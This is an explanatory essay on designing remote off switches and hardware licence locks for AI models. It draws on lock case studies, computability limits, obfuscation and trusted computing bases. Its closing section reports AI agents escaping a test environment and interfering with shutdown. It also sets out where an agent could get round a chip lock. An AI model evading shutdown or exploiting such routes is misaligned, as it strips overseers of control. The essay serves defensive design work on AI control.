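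Governments have begun to restrict foreign suppliers' remote access to equipment. Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed rules that would let the EU exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors, including energy. As a result, equipment owners may lose the maker's remote maintenance.

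Outsiders can attack the same connections. In December 2025 hackers broke into control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar sites and destroyed its software, according to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The sites kept producing power, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. An attacker would want to do the same to a fail-open off switch, so that the AI model keeps running but its operator can no longer shut it down.

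### Comparing the cases

Whether a limit relied on a server does not by itself explain whether it lasted. The nuclear locks and the train locks both worked without one, but soldiers guarded the weapons, while Dragon Sector could examine the trains with their operator's permission. An unbroken limit is also weak evidence of security if few people have tried to break it, and the last column of the table covers only known attempts.

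| Case | Who held the device | Did the limit need a server? | Who wanted it gone | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter | Miners | No | Thousands of miners, for profit | No. The first version failed within three weeks, the second within about a year |
| Activation Lock | Thieves and buyers of stolen phones | Yes, during setup | Organized gangs handling tens of thousands of phones a year in London alone | Partly, and better since 2026 |
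| Harvesters | Russian looters | Yes, to send the lock command | A few thieves | Apparently at first; the later outcome is unknown |
| Polish trains | Railways and workshops | No | A few companies, with expert help | No |
| PlugX removal | Owners unaware of the infection | Yes | Almost nobody | Yes, except where USB drives reinfected a computer |
| Nuclear code locks | American and allied forces | No | Very few people, under armed guard | No known bypass |
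| Smart-meter switches | Households | Yes | Customers in debt | No known mass attack |
| Yutong buses | Bus operators | Yes | Operators that want control over updates | No known use |
| Solar inverters | Homes and power companies | Usually | Owners and some governments | Some Deye units stopped working in 2024 |

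## Whether a lock can hold on a general-purpose system

A harvester or a smart meter does one job, but an AI chip can run any program, and a leading model can attempt almost any task a user describes. Critics of remote locks cite several arguments from computer science that nobody can reliably restrict such a general system. Each argument is sound within its limits, but those limits matter a great deal for an off switch.

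### Removing one function from a general-purpose computer

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hacker conference, the writer Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except those that somebody wants to forbid. He compared the computer to a wheel, which nobody can design to work for everyone except bank robbers. Lawmakers, he argued, instead treat programs as features that a manufacturer can remove, like hands-free phones in cars, which a law can ban because a car without one is still a car.

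The difficulty is that every program consists of the same few basic operations. Suppose a chipmaker removed the multiplication instruction to stop owners from running AI models. A program could still multiply, because

*a* × *b* = ((*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> − (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>) / 4

and the program can look up the squares in a stored table. The rest is addition, subtraction and division by four, which in binary only shifts the digits. The program would run slowly but give the right answers. Blocking a program by name is no more reliable, since an owner can run it inside an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions as data and carries them out.

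Restrictions on a model's answers have a similar weakness. If a classifier blocks a request for a complete harmful program, the user can ask one at a time for its parts, many of which honest programmers also need.

Doctorow said that when companies want a computer to do only one job, they sell "a fully functional computer with spyware on it". The added software keeps the owner from installing other programs or seeing what is running. Sony BMG's rootkit was one of his examples.

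Doctorow's claim was about what engineers knew how to do in 2011, and he did not offer a proof. He also went too far in predicting that such bans would be "wholly ineffective." The Xbox One resisted attackers for more than twelve years. It refused to run any program without a valid signature from Microsoft, so Microsoft did not have to recognize every forbidden program. An off switch is simpler because it stops all programs. His argument is therefore much stronger against removing one capability than against shutting a machine down.

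### What Rice's theorem rules out

A developer who wants to check each program before it runs and reject the dangerous ones faces a limit that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that, for any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can examine every possible program and always finish with the correct answer about whether it has that property. The theorem covers only behavior; an algorithm can easily check whether a program's text contains a particular word, for example.

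The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

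A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program *M* stops, a programmer could write a second program that simulates *M* in isolation and performs a forbidden action only if the simulation ends. The second program is unsafe exactly when *M* stops, so correctly checking its safety would also show whether *M* stops.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would pass any test of practical length.

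Pérez-Acle also shows that, for a simple prohibition, a checker can confirm every violation by running the program until the forbidden action occurs, but it cannot clear every safe program, because one that has behaved well for a billion steps may still misbehave on the next. Secrecy is harder to check. If a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds, no method can confirm every leak, because an output that has stopped for good looks the same as one that is only delayed.

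### Finite machines and ordinary programs

Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that works for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers can also restrict which programs they accept. Linux does this with small programs that extend the core of the operating system. Its verifier accepts only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

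The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. On a real machine, a checker could in principle follow a program through every possible state of its memory, but the number of states doubles with each added bit. A program with only 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A time limit does not make checking much easier in the worst case. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for roughly as long as the limit. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

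Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. A separate experiment tested eight checkers, each on programs written to defeat it, and only the checker that ran the programs for the full time allowed was always right. Random toy programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write, but the results suggest that a check may work well on ordinary software and badly against an opponent who has studied it.

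A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its answers always stops, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building a guarantee of stopping into AI systems from the start. But a model that always stops can still behave badly before stopping, and nobody can test every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that accepts prompts of a million tokens has 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible prompts of that length. Rice's theorem becomes a problem again if the model can also write and run programs.

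### Hiding a lock inside software

A developer who cannot control a customer's machine might try to hide the license check inside the model's software so that the customer cannot find and remove it. Programmers call this obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into one that does the same thing but is hard to understand.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that the strongest form of obfuscation is impossible in general. Their definition, virtual black-box security, requires that an attacker who has the scrambled code learn nothing useful that they couldn't learn by running the program and looking at its answers. They constructed programs that no scrambling can protect in this way. Roughly, such a program reveals its secret when given a working copy of itself as input. Anyone who holds the code, however scrambled, can supply that input, but someone who can only send the program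 questions has no practical way to produce it.

The result rules out a method that hides every program, but it may still be possible to hide particular ones. Barak and his colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Researchers published the first plausible method for general programs in 2013. Jain, Lin and Sahai later based one on well-founded assumptions, according to the review of the field in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026).

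The size of obfuscated programs is still a serious obstacle. An early implementation turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes. In one family of methods, even after improvements, the obfuscated program grew with the fifth power of the original's size, so doubling the original made the result 32 times as large. Newer methods are more efficient, but a model with a trillion weights is far larger than anything researchers have obfuscated this way.

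Even perfect obfuscation would not provide an off switch, because the customer could copy the obfuscated program to many machines without understanding it. The customer could also save the program's state while the license was valid and restore that state after the license expired. A reliable limit needs a counter that the customer cannot reset, which requires trusted hardware. The obfuscation result matters less once a developer has that hardware. For example, the main security block in Petrie's chip lock contains no secrets.

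### Checkers that need constant updates

New models and new attacks keep appearing, so a program that detects dangerous behavior needs regular updates, which an attacker could hijack, as in the SolarWinds case. The detector also has to read text or code that an adversary wrote, and that input may exploit a flaw in the detector.

Adding rules never produces a complete detector. Pérez-Acle shows that if a rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it also fails to approve some safe program of about the rulebook's length. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if the search succeeds. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it, and the program does nothing. It is therefore safe but unapproved. The developer could add a special rule for this program, but the longer rulebook would then fail to approve another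 safe program.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that using another AI system as the supervisor runs into the same limit, because a supervisor capable of auditing a fully general system would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor too. The paper also proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself.

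Engineers can limit the damage from a compromised detector by connecting it to the off switch through a simple device that passes on only a few fixed messages, such as "alarm" or "no alarm." An attacker who takes over the detector then cannot send other commands to the switch. If the detector also reports at regular intervals, the switch can treat silence as a fault. The attacker could still raise false alarms or keep reporting that all is well. A false all-clear has the same effect as an ordinary missed detection, which developers already have to expect from classifiers.

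### Why stopping is easier to guarantee

All of these limits apply to judging what a program does, and an off switch can work without making that judgment. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before it breaks one. As Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result, a monitor can enforce a rule this way only if the program's sequence of actions is enough to show whether it has obeyed the rule, and any violation is visible at a definite point in that sequence.

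"Never compute without a valid license" meets both conditions. "Never help a criminal" fails because a customer's purpose may not appear in the record. "Answer every customer eventually" fails because the answer could still come, however long a customer has waited. A monitor can therefore guarantee that a system stops but not that it keeps working, so no lock of this kind can rule out accidental outages.

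Basin and coauthors also distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. For instance, a lock cannot stop time from passing, so it can enforce a deadline only by blocking the computation.

The counter in Petrie's chip lock shows how a fixed circuit can limit programs that it does not understand. Suppose each valid license adds *L* operations to a block's allowance. Let *n* be the number of licenses the block has accepted, *u* the number of operations it has performed and *a* the allowance left. The circuit follows three rules:

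1. When it accepts a license, it adds *L* to *a*.
2. When it performs an operation, it subtracts one from *a*, and it performs none when *a* is zero.
3. When the power fails, it sets *a* to zero.

It follows that

*u* + *a* ≤ *L* × *n*

always holds. Both sides start at zero. Accepting a license raises each side by *L*. Performing an operation moves one unit from *a* to *u*, so the left side stays the same, and a power failure can only reduce it. Since *a* is never negative, the block can never perform more than *L* × *n* operations.

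The proof holds whatever the chip is computing, whether that is a spreadsheet, an AI model or software written specifically to defeat the lock. Gumbau Mezquita's result about systems that modify themselves does not affect the proof, because the circuit never changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that engineers can verify a single fixed system in principle, though the work may be impractical for a large one.

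### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The system stays secure even if everything outside the base is faulty or hostile. A small base is easier to check and has fewer places for a mistake.

Gekker and colleagues write that the most advanced protected processors rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose a model's weights if an attacker compromised it. If 30 such components each had an independent 1 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 26 percent, compared with 3 percent for three components. Their secure weight module would reduce the set of components that must be trusted to one device with no operating system or general-purpose instruction set.

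A simple device is also a better candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification under every condition. Testing cannot give the same assurance. A signature checker that takes a 128-bit nonce and a 512-bit signature has 2<sup>640</sup> possible inputs, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Gekker and colleagues think formal verification is probably impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors, but they suggest other uses, such as network equipment that provably limits how much data an agent can send out. They also expect AI coding tools to reduce the cost of such proofs, which few engineers have had the skill to write.

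A proof about a design holds for the physical device only if the factory builds the circuit as designed, nobody disturbs it with a laser or a sudden change in voltage, and the signature method remains secure. A voltage attack broke the Xbox One's permanent startup program even though the program was small. Attackers can't change a permanent circuit, but neither can designers who find a mistake in it.

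### What the small circuit has to control

The inequality limits the operations that pass through one block. To limit the whole chip, the designers must also make sure the chip cannot do useful work without the blocks. Proving that the small circuit works does not establish this, because the requirement applies to the entire chip.

Engineers can check this claim, at least in part, despite Rice's theorem, because the theorem concerns a program's behavior and the claim concerns the layout of the wires. A program can treat the chip as a network, remove all the security blocks and look for any remaining path from the inputs to the outputs. The search would take a long time on a large chip, but it would finish. It would not show whether someone could still do useful work with a section that is cut off from the outputs, perhaps by rewiring it. People would have to judge that by trying to break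 the lock.

Every enforcement point must likewise control something essential. OpenAI's inference engine is a good enforcement point because a research job cannot get answers from the model without it. A license check in the software around an open-weight model controls nothing essential, since the user can delete the check and keep the model. Cutting a computer off from the network stops an agent that needs a model on a remote server, but not one whose model runs on the same machine.

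### Copies and imitations

A lock circuit limits only the chip that contains it. If someone has another copy of the model on chips without a lock, they can keep running it even if every lock holds. Shutdown therefore depends on how well the developer has protected the weights.

Even if every copy of a model were stopped, a customer might still have an imitation made through distillation, which doesn't require seeing the weights. Gekker and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem even for a perfect secure weight module. The module could return less information with each answer, hide the model's reasoning, add random noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but all of these measures would make the model somewhat less useful to honest customers. Cryptographers spent decades learning how a device can use a secret key without leaking it, and Gekker and colleagues know of no comparable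 body of research for AI models.

### The computers behind the key

The licensing circuit accepts whatever the authorizer signs, so the trusted computing base also includes the people and machines that decide what to sign. Those machines may run ordinary operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code. There are too many chip renewals for people to approve one at a time, so a program must grant most of them, using a list of approved customers that somebody could alter.

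The authorizer can shrink this part of the base too, by keeping the list small and using a dedicated signing device. The device accepts only a few fixed fields, such as a group of chips and a number of days, so keyholders can easily read the whole order. This protects against altered orders, but not against a customer who lied to get approval.

The authorizer also has to decide when to refuse a renewal, which again requires judging behavior. It does not need a perfect checker, because it can refuse whenever it is unsure, but this means more interruptions for honest customers. If 10,000 customers renew every day and the authorizer wrongly refuses one renewal in 1,000, about ten customers a day will have to appeal before their current licenses run out. If licenses last several days, most of these customers could keep working during the appeal.

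### When the adversary is the model

The attacker could also be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment where the company was testing them. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

No program an agent runs on a locked chip can exceed the limit, because the proof covers all software. Physical attacks are harder for an agent than for the chip's owner. Gekker and colleagues note that agents can make thousands of attempts in parallel at machine speed, but cannot plug in a device or read a password written in a notebook without a person's help. A chip lock is therefore likely to be strongest in the developer's own data center, where the people with access to the hardware want the lock to work.

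The agent's best opportunities to get around the lock are in the systems surrounding it. A developer may give agents broad access to its internal network, and some of the computers there may help issue renewals. Gekker and colleagues write that agents combine an insider's access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale. They advise giving each agent only the permissions its current task requires, and only until the task ends.

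They also warn against relying on one agent to approve another's actions. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action works because they have different knowledge and tend to make different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data may share blind spots and fall for the same deceptive input. Similarly, if three keyholders each ask the same model whether an order looks right, their signatures may reflect little more than one opinion.

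Agents may also write the software that handles renewals. Building it twice and comparing the results helps defend against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, but it would not reveal a flaw in the source code, because both builds would contain it. People would have to review the code itself, or rely on a formal proof whose specification they have checked. That is feasible for a few thousand lines of signing software, but much less so for all the software in a data center.
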